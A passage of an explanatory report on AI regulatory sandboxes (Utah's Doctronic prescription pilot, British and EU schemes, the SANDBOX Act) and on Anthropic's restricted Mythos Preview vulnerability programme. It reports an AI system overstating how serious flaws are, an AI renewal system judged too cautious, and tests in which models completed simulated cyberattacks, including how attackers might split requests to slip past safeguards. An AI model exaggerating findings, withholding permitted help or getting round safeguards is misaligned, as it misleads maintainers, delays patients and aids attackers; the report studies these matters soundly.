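A government department could take 200 old benefit claims on which a tribunal has since ruled, remove the names, and give the claims to caseworkers who don't know the outcome. Half of the caseworkers, chosen at random, would use the assistant. The department could then compare how often each group reached the tribunal's answer and how long it took. In 20 of the claims, it could also have the assistant's summary leave out an important medical letter, to see how many caseworkers opened the file and found it.

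## Regulatory sandboxes in Utah, Britain and the European Union

Since January 2026, people in Utah whose prescriptions have run out have been able to ask an AI system built by Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew them. State law normally reserves this decision for licensed prescribers, but Utah permits the trial through a regulatory sandbox. The trial therefore tests both the AI system and the rule that a licensed person must approve each renewal.

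### How Utah set aside its licensing rules

A 2024 law, SB 149, created Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and lets the state temporarily suspend particular rules for a particular AI product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to authorise prescription renewals. Despite its title, all three parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The division won't treat the AI's authorisations as practising without a licence, or discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI approved.

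Doctronic must still obey every law that the agreement doesn't set aside, including federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the agency not intervening, and the agency could change its plans at any time.

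The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The agreement lists 192 drugs and combinations, among them contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. Doctronic left out injectable drugs, and the list also omits warfarin, lithium and methotrexate, which need regular blood tests. But some of the listed drugs are risky, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. A gap in treatment with these can lead to a stroke, and a wrong renewal can cause serious bleeding.

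Ketorolac, a strong painkiller, is an odd choice. US labelling limits the tablets to five days because of the risk of bleeding and kidney damage, so a 30-day renewal would be wrong for almost anyone. The drug also comes as eye drops, but the list doesn't specify a form. Doctronic promised to keep renewals of each drug within accepted care, which ought to prevent this mistake. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

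### How the AI decides

In a hypothetical case that follows the steps in the agreement, a woman's prescription for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, has run out. She proves her identity online and photographs the bottle. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

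Otherwise, the AI asks why she takes lisinopril and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. If her answers fit the medical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal, and the pharmacist sees that it came from an AI. If they don't, the case goes to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor's review.

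If she takes over-the-counter ibuprofen, the AI will know only if she mentions it. Ibuprofen can raise her blood pressure and, taken with lisinopril, damage her kidneys. Her doctor's notes might mention it. In May 2026, state officials considered whether to require Doctronic to get access to patients' health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access against the information that American prescribers routinely have when they renew a prescription.

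That is a fair comparison, since Doctronic points out in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. But records would be useful for the trial even if the AI never saw them. If independent doctors compared the records of 100 patients with what those patients had told the AI, the state would learn how often the AI was given wrong information.

### Three stages of review

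The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

As in the phases of a clinical trial, more people are exposed as the evidence grows. But a release gate needs stated criteria. The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but not the score Doctronic needs to move to the next stage. State officials later wrote that Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety. Without a number, they will have to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results.

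Accounts of the second stage also differ. The agreement requires doctors to review every second-stage decision, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If five of 1,000 renewals were dangerous, doctors who reviewed all 1,000 could catch all five, while a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 60% of the time. The head of the AI office can amend the plan in writing, so the state may have agreed to a change.

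### Liability, reports and stopping the pilot

If a renewal harms a patient, the patient can still sue Doctronic, and Doctronic must protect the two state agencies from any resulting claims. The agreement doesn't specify what the patient would have to prove. Someone suing a doctor normally has to show that the care fell below the standard of a competent doctor, while someone suing a manufacturer may have to show that the product was defective. It isn't obvious which test a court would apply to software that prescribes. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford University, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

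Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals the AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, any complaints, and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm it becomes aware of, but it may not hear about much of it. A patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding six weeks after a renewal probably won't tell Doctronic. The state could look for such cases in hospital records, with patients' permission.

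The state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement becomes void and the licensing division can enforce the usual rules again. No event, such as a first serious injury, automatically stops the pilot. Broad discretion is useful because officials can't foresee every problem. But the AI office is part of the Utah Department of Commerce, which published *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, and stopping a partnership it publicly called groundbreaking would be embarrassing. An automatic pause would make it easier for officials to stop the pilot when they should.

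The agreement runs for 12 months from signing, and the state may extend it once by up to 12 more. Without an extension, it would have ended on 24 October 2026. The launch came more than two months into the agreement, and Doctronic was still in the first stage seven months later.

### The first five months

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care also differs from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

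The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy first reported on the pilot after about three months, in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's analysis rated the risk to patients no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in cases where doctors and the AI had disagreed. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits so far, such as help in several languages and at night.

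The lack of serious incidents reveals little about the AI, because a doctor had to approve every prescription. The doctors' disagreements reveal more. The state published figures for the first five months as percentages, and this table applies them to 1,000 requests (the real number was small):

| What happened | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **The AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| The first doctor agreed | 655 |
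| The first doctor wanted more information, but a second would have renewed | about 43 |
| Neither doctor would have renewed without more information | about 22 |
| **The AI passed the case to a doctor** | **280** |
| The doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| The doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The 97% figure favors the AI because a second doctor reviewed a case only if the first had doubts, so the second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. If second doctors had also reviewed the other 655 cases and objected to 5% of them, there would have been about 33 more disputed renewals.

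Doctors disagree about renewals, so 100% is unrealistic to expect. It is hard to say whether 91% is good without knowing how often a second doctor in an ordinary clinic questions renewals that a first doctor has approved.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and were checking recommendations the AI had already made. People tend to go along with a recommendation they have already seen, so it would be better for some reviewers to decide before seeing the AI's. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review.

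Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it was too cautious. Responding to the same figures, the state's AI office said it was in no hurry for that to happen. Excess caution delays renewals for some patients, so adjusting the system could help them. But the 91% describes the system before any adjustment. A version that approves more of the difficult cases will probably make more mistakes on them, and Doctronic should have to repeat the first stage with it. Mello warned more broadly that a company could win approval for a tool and then change it substantially with much less scrutiny.

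### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had told the board about the pilot only after its launch. The board also argued that a refill is a medical decision, because each time somebody has to check whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether it interacts badly with anything new. Patients who skip these checks may spend years on a treatment that no longer suits them.

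The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division pointed out that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The AI also had to ask about the things the board had listed, and patients still needed to see a doctor at regular intervals. The two officials added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions.

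This is a good answer for the first stage, in which a patient gets a doctor's approval and is also asked questions that a busy clinic might skip. But the board was worried about the pilot's later stages, and in the third, at least 90% of renewals would be processed without a doctor seeing them. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made this point in its own letter, as did the scholars it cited. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, also wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

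The reply about earlier medical advice is weaker. Reviewers can suggest many improvements to a plan and still think it's a bad idea, and KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the officials' letter didn't give the reviewers' overall conclusions.

The failure to consult the board was also avoidable. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and make policy, and promised to share the pilot's performance results with the board. Somebody could have sent the board the proposal in October 2025, before the agreement took effect.

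Board members were also concerned about whether doctors could keep their patients out of the pilot. Zach Boyd, the head of the AI office, said doctors couldn't, because the decision was up to the patient. This respects patients' choices, but some doctors prescribe only a few months of a drug at a time so that the patient has to come back for a check. A simple remedy would be to let doctors tick a box on the original prescription reading "see me before renewing", which the AI would have to obey.

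The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the March meeting that he was afraid nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

### Utah's later pilots

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more health pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one by August AI that resembles Doctronic's. It is limited to stable adults taking long-term medicines, and the app also screens them for suicidal thoughts. In another, by Expect Fitness, an AI plans exercises for women with pelvic-floor problems, and physiotherapists review the plans at first. Both companies need written permission from regulators before reducing human oversight.

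The third, by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because its AI writes new prescriptions. It scans a patient's face, scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' within about a week, then checks at least 10% each month. These groups are less than half the size of Doctronic's, which is reasonable because the usual side effects are redness and peeling.

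Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and the board chose a doctor to oversee the reviews. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, also reports a role for outside evaluators. Utah seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic, and such learning is one purpose of a sandbox. It has learned much less about whether an AI can safely renew prescriptions without a doctor, because the only results it had published when it approved the new pilots came from the stage in which a doctor approved everything.

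### The AI Airlock

Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. The agency uses it to work out how to test such products. Companies that take part still need the usual approval before selling their products.

In December 2024, the agency announced five products for the pilot:

| Product | What it does |
|---|---|
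| Lenus Stratify | Predicts which patients with a chronic lung disease are likely to become seriously ill |
| Philips' radiology software | Drafts the summary at the end of a scan report |
| SmartGuideline | Answers clinicians' questions using national medical guidelines |
| OncoFlow | Helps plan treatment for cancer patients |
| FAMOS | Monitors other AI products after hospitals begin using them |

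Existing rules for medical devices don't fully cover the questions these products raised. Unlike a thermometer, which is either accurate or not, a program that writes a paragraph can get nine facts right and invent a tenth. The regulator has to decide how testers should check for invented facts and how many are too many. A doctor may need to know why a patient got a high risk score before acting on it. A product that worked well at approval can get worse when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients.

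The agency published reports on the pilot in 2025. They cover methods of testing, explaining and monitoring AI products and areas where manufacturers need clearer guidance, but they don't determine whether the products help patients. A second group of seven products, including tools for taking clinical notes and detecting eye disease, followed in late 2025.

The Airlock's workshops and simulations put few patients at risk, but they are less realistic than the Utah pilot, since a doctor in a simulation knows that nobody will suffer if she trusts a wrong summary. The Utah pilot involves real patients and prescriptions, which makes it more realistic but exposes those patients to risk. A sensible order would be to settle the methods in something like the Airlock first, including the pass mark that Utah's agreement lacks, and then try the product on patients.

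### The AI Growth Lab

In October 2025, the British government proposed a more ambitious sandbox, the AI Growth Lab. Companies would have tested AI products in fields such as health, transport and professional services while the government temporarily suspended or changed rules that stood in the way. Ministers gave the example of housing, where a planning application can run to thousands of pages and take 18 months. Some rules would have stayed in force, including those on consumer protection, safety, workers' rights and intellectual property. The government asked for views on whether it or individual regulators should run the scheme.

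The scheme the government launched in June 2026 is advisory, so it can help a company understand the law but can't suspend it.

For many companies, advice may be enough. Firms often avoid a product because they can't tell whether it is legal, and an answer from the regulator costs much less than a waiver and puts nobody at extra risk. The Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox relied on guidance as well as on relaxing rules. But a British version of Doctronic would gain little from advice alone. British law lets only certain qualified people prescribe most medicines, so the regulator would tell the company that its product was illegal, which the company would presumably already know.

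The government has also put off a way to find out whether its rules are any good. Explaining a rule to companies produces no evidence about whether to keep or loosen it. Utah, by contrast, will have evidence that its licensing rule is too strict for some drugs if its AI eventually renews thousands of prescriptions safely without a doctor, and evidence for keeping the rule if patients come to harm.

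### The EU's sandbox rules

Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries, but companies do not have to take part. A company that does agrees on a plan with the national authority, then develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time, sometimes in real conditions. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence when it seeks approval for its product. The report is made public only if both the company and the authority agree.

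The AI Act still applies inside an EU sandbox. A company that sticks to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for any damage to other people. The authority can suspend a test that creates serious risks nobody can reduce.

The next three articles fill in the details:

| Article | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 58 | Common rules for admission and running a sandbox, which is normally free for small firms |
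| 59 | Reusing personal data, without asking people again, to develop AI for certain public purposes such as health or transport safety |
| 60 | Real-world tests of some high-risk AI systems outside a sandbox |

Under Article 59, the company may use personal data only if anonymous or synthetic data won't do. It must keep the data in a separate environment and delete them afterwards. It may share the original data only as EU data-protection law allows, and it can't share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside.

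Article 60 of the EU's AI Act resembles the rules for medical research. If an employer wants to try an AI that ranks job applicants, the developer must get a test plan approved. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once by another six. Applicants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw without explanation. It must also be possible to reverse or ignore the AI's decisions, so the employer could have a person review the ranking before sending any rejections. Utah has no such condition, and the harm from wrongly renewing a prescription for a blood thinner can't be reversed in this way.

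Governments originally had until August 2026 to open their sandboxes, but the EU has moved the deadline to August 2027. Countries can share a sandbox, so there may be fewer than 27. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025. On 4 December 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes. Council recommendations aren't legally binding, so governments that are behind schedule don't have to open their sandboxes before the deadline.

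The delay matters most to small companies, which are less able than large ones to pay lawyers to interpret the AI Act and may depend on free advice from a sandbox. The EU has also delayed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, so most of these companies should still get some help before the duties apply. But they will have less time to use it than if the sandboxes had kept to their original deadline.

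### The SANDBOX Act

In September 2025, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill to create a sandbox for US federal rules. A company would apply to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver, explaining the risks of its product and how it would reduce them. The agency responsible for the rule would have about 90 days to decide, and would be treated as agreeing if it did not respond. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

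Supporters argue that many federal rules were written for work done by people, because their drafters couldn't have imagined anything else. Changing such a rule can take years, which a start-up may not have. The bill would also require reports to Congress on the waivers, so legislators could repeal rules that proved unnecessary. It could make the process more open, too. Doctronic now relies on the Food and Drug Administration's informal decision to leave it alone, whereas a written waiver would come with conditions that the public could read.

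Critics, including Public Citizen, object that the bill would expose the public to untested products to help companies. The bill's details support some of this criticism. An agency that receives 300 applications in a month may miss the deadline for the most complicated ones, which are likely to include the most dangerous. The White House could also overrule an agency's refusal, even though the agency's staff know far more about aircraft or medicines. And a company that has served millions of customers under a waiver for ten years isn't running a trial in any useful sense.

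Most of these faults look fixable. Silence could count as refusal, and companies would still get answers as long as Congress paid for enough staff to give them. A waiver could also cap the number of users, with the cap rising only when the company met a stated safety target. The override is harder to fix, because its purpose is to let the White House overrule reluctant agencies.

### Whether sandboxes work

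The best evidence about the effects of sandboxes comes from finance. In research for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli and three colleagues found that entering the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its chance of raising any capital by about 50%. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

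Regulators tend to admit strong firms to sandboxes, which complicates comparisons between admitted firms and others. Suppose 100 firms apply and the regulator takes the 40 with the best products and managers. Without any help, 32 of those 40 (80%) would survive for five years, as would 30 of the other 60 (50%). The admitted firms' survival rate would therefore be 30 percentage points higher even if the sandbox had no effect.

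Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing firms that had already entered with similar firms that passed the same selection but joined in later groups. This is much better than comparing them with rejected firms, though the earliest entrants may still have been the best prepared. A regulator could do better by drawing lots among borderline applicants. If it had 60 acceptable applicants for 40 places, it could admit the best 20 outright and choose the other 20 at random from the remaining 40.

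Even a real effect on funding doesn't show that the products are good. Investors may put in money because they see admission to a sandbox as a seal of approval. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is meant to prevent this. It says that the state doesn't endorse the company's AI, and it bars the company from mentioning the agreement in advertising without permission. But investors can still read interviews that Doctronic's founders give about the pilot.

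Funding and survival are also poor measures of safety. A lender that hides its fees well may attract investors, survive for years and leave its customers worse off. A study of safety would need to follow customers inside and outside the sandbox and count those who lost money or couldn't repay a loan. Neither the funding study nor the acceptance and launch figures that the Financial Conduct Authority published in 2017 measured this.

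Utah could measure it for prescriptions by randomly assigning patients who want a renewal either to the AI or to the ordinary route through a clinic. Pharmacy and hospital records would then show how many days each patient went without medicine and how many patients came to serious harm. This would test the claimed benefit as well as the risk. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. If the AI makes renewals easier, its patients should have fewer gaps in treatment, and a few hundred patients might be enough to detect a large improvement.

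Detecting harm would take many more patients. If 1% of patients normally had a serious problem with their medicine within 90 days and the AI doubled that to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Doctronic's first two stages cover 1,250 patients in total, so the state could stop reviewing every decision before it had enough patients to detect a doubling of serious harm.

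## Claude Mythos Preview and release to selected users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to release the model to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws that let an attacker steal data or take over a computer. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In a restricted release called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

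The flaws are AI-generated discoveries, and as with the AI-designed phages, only the successes need containment, because an attacker can use a report of a real flaw to break in. A false report wastes a programmer's time but doesn't help an attacker.

### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their own systems by attacking them.

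Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using Claude and gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups. The credits mainly cover AI work, although people's time turned out to be much scarcer than AI work. In August, Anthropic announced a fund for open-source security that added $35 million, also in Claude credits.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

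### From a suspected flaw to a repair

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. When one of its models finds a possible flaw, the company can pass it to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic sends the report privately to the software's maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after the code. They write a patch, users install it, and Anthropic later publishes the details.

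Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by a Claude model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by the firm | 6,009 |
| Reported privately to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, but they count a flaw as real even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers see no need to fix it. The rate also excludes the 3,225 of 5,087 reports (63%) that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

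Maintainers have to test unchecked reports themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automatic scanner didn't describe security flaws, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it also has a commercial interest in this debate.

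Claude also overstates how serious the flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Claude's ratings don't help maintainers with little time decide which report to read first, because nearly every flaw is rated urgent.

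The number of repairs is in dispute. Anthropic publishes a ledger with a line for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity, of VulnCheck, found only 217 marked as fixed there, while Anthropic's summary lists 629. Anthropic usually waits 45 days after a patch before revealing a flaw, which may explain some of the gap. But the summary already listed 421 patches around the start of September, and most of those should have passed the 45-day wait by November. Anthropic could settle the matter by explaining how the two counts relate.

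### Time for repairs

In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the first totals to a security mailing list. Anthropic had privately reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, and 97 had patches. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. The number of reported flaws with no known patch grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that rate of patching, clearing them would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

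The real backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some reports are duplicates or mistakes. Still, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. It also gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, but maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 by then, so the average presumably leaves out the slow ones.

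Companies with paid staff can move faster on their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

The figures for all partners are less encouraging. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source search added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one high or critical flaw, about 28% of those flaws would be patched. The true share could be higher because one patch can fix several flaws, or lower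 because some patches must have gone to minor flaws.

These totals come from only 33 organisations. Anthropic expects the full impact to be at least five times larger, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. There are about 200 partners, so to reach a fivefold total, those who didn't answer would need to have found, on average, about four-fifths as many flaws as those who did. That seems optimistic, because about three-quarters of the partners joined in June or later and had at most two months to search.

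A patch also protects only the people who install it. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack computers that don't have the patch yet, and AI makes this quicker.

The interval gave some large companies time to repair a lot of their own software, but it was much too short for open-source volunteers. The damage seems limited so far. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used two of them, although there may be other attacks that the victims haven't noticed.

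### Deadlines for publication

Security researchers usually give maintainers a deadline, after which they publish the flaw whether or not a patch exists. The threat of publication discourages companies from ignoring reports, and publication lets users protect themselves. In November, Anthropic announced much shorter deadlines for flaws it reports from the start of 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* gives the changes:

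| Situation | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical flaw without a patch | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaw without a patch | 90 days | 45 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's reason is that someone else's AI is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Honest researchers have already found some of the same flaws as Anthropic. Garrity counted 18 flaws in the ledger that already had patches when Anthropic reported them. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it.

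Suppose an attacker's AI has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw on any given day. The chance that the attacker knows about it is 26% after 30 days and 60% after 90, so keeping the flaw secret for a long time protects people less than it seems to. But publishing an unpatched flaw tells every attacker at once, so a shorter disclosure deadline helps only if it gets the flaw patched sooner or if users can defend themselves without a patch. A software company can respond to a shorter deadline by moving more programmers onto the problem, which a volunteer with forty unread reports can't do.

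Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets maintainers who are making progress ask for 14 more days. Anthropic also tries to agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports. It is also giving them an extra 30 days for serious flaws that have already passed the old 90-day deadline, which suggests that even 90 days was often too short.

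Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, is moving towards the same 30-day limit but won't reach it until January 2028. Its slower timetable looks wiser for open-source projects because it gives them a year to find help. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) keeps reports private by default, which is easier on maintainers but puts less pressure on a company that doesn't want to fix a flaw.

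### Secrecy

At first, Glasswing partners had to keep what they found inside the programme, so a partner that discovered a new kind of flaw couldn't freely warn a competitor with the same problem. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings and tools with regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they follow the usual rules of responsible disclosure, according to Quartz (2026).

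Asked about the old terms, Anthropic said the partners had requested confidentiality themselves. Their wish is easy to understand, since a bank would not want a list of its unrepaired flaws to circulate. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes a spokesperson as saying there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) and that the protections were part of the agreements partners signed. For anyone outside the programme, it makes little difference whether the protections were in those agreements or in a separate NDA.

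Another complaint was that outsiders had to take Anthropic's results on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, called the project a fantastic publicity move and objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that the company wouldn't release details. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

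Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the complaint about trust. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but if Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. This resembles the sealed draft that a scientist could deposit before showing an idea to an AI.

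A hash proves only that Anthropic had written a certain description by the time it published the hash, not that the flaw is real or serious. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so they don't prove when Claude found anything. An outside auditor could give the public much more information without helping attackers by checking a random sample of 200 unpublished flaws under a promise of secrecy, then publishing how many were real, new and serious.

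### What governments tested, and what they controlled

Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI has to carry out a multi-step attack. The institute also tests other companies' models, so this is some evidence against Schneier's view, though attacking a network is a different skill from finding a new flaw in code. The ranges had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-guarded company.

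In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with developers to test models before release, some of them in classified settings. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute. Classified tests can be more realistic, because officials can use secret knowledge of how foreign states attack computers. But the public can't see what the tests were or how well a model did, so it can't judge how strict the testing was.

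These agreements are voluntary and don't give the testers a veto. In the summer of 2026, however, the US government used export controls to order the suspension of all access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and to Fable 5, a version for the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, after the government approved. A partner abroad could therefore lose access to the model because of a US government decision, even if it followed all of Anthropic's rules.

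The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that in May the Pentagon was using Mythos to repair government software even as it rushed to stop using Anthropic's products. Other federal agencies had begun removing those products in February.

### Public versions with safeguards

Fable 5 came out in June, about two months after Mythos Preview, which is less than the 90 days that maintainers then had to write a patch. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its answers on dangerous subjects. Outsiders had no access to the model in April, but once they gained it in June, safety depended on whether the safeguards detected dangerous requests.

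Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a fixed kind of output, such as a suggested patch. Users don't talk to the model, so they can't ask it to write an attack. These products are more limited than the oracle that Armstrong and his colleagues imagined, which would answer any question. But a list of flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic's scanning product is for code the customer owns. Anyone can copy open-source code, so the company has to be sure that the person scanning it intends to fix it.

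In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for security professionals and created three tiers of access. It then tested the safeguards by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated attacks five times each:

| Access | Who can get it | Main use | Attacks completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anyone | Reviewing and repairing code | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating attacks and confirming flaws | 4 |
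| Red Team | Organisations only | Attacking systems they have permission to test | 34 |
| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and similar | Not reported |

For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first message. Under Defense access, they stopped 46, and the model completed the attack in the other four. The model was therefore limited by the safeguards rather than by a lack of skill. A real attacker would try to disguise the request, for example by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, so these results probably overstate how well the safeguards would work in practice.

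Opus 5.5 is an ordinary commercial model, but without safeguards it scored 67.6% on this kind of test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. By September, Anthropic's general products had the ability it had kept from the public in April. Mythos 5.2 also costs about two-thirds less per word than Mythos Preview did.

### GPT-6 Astra

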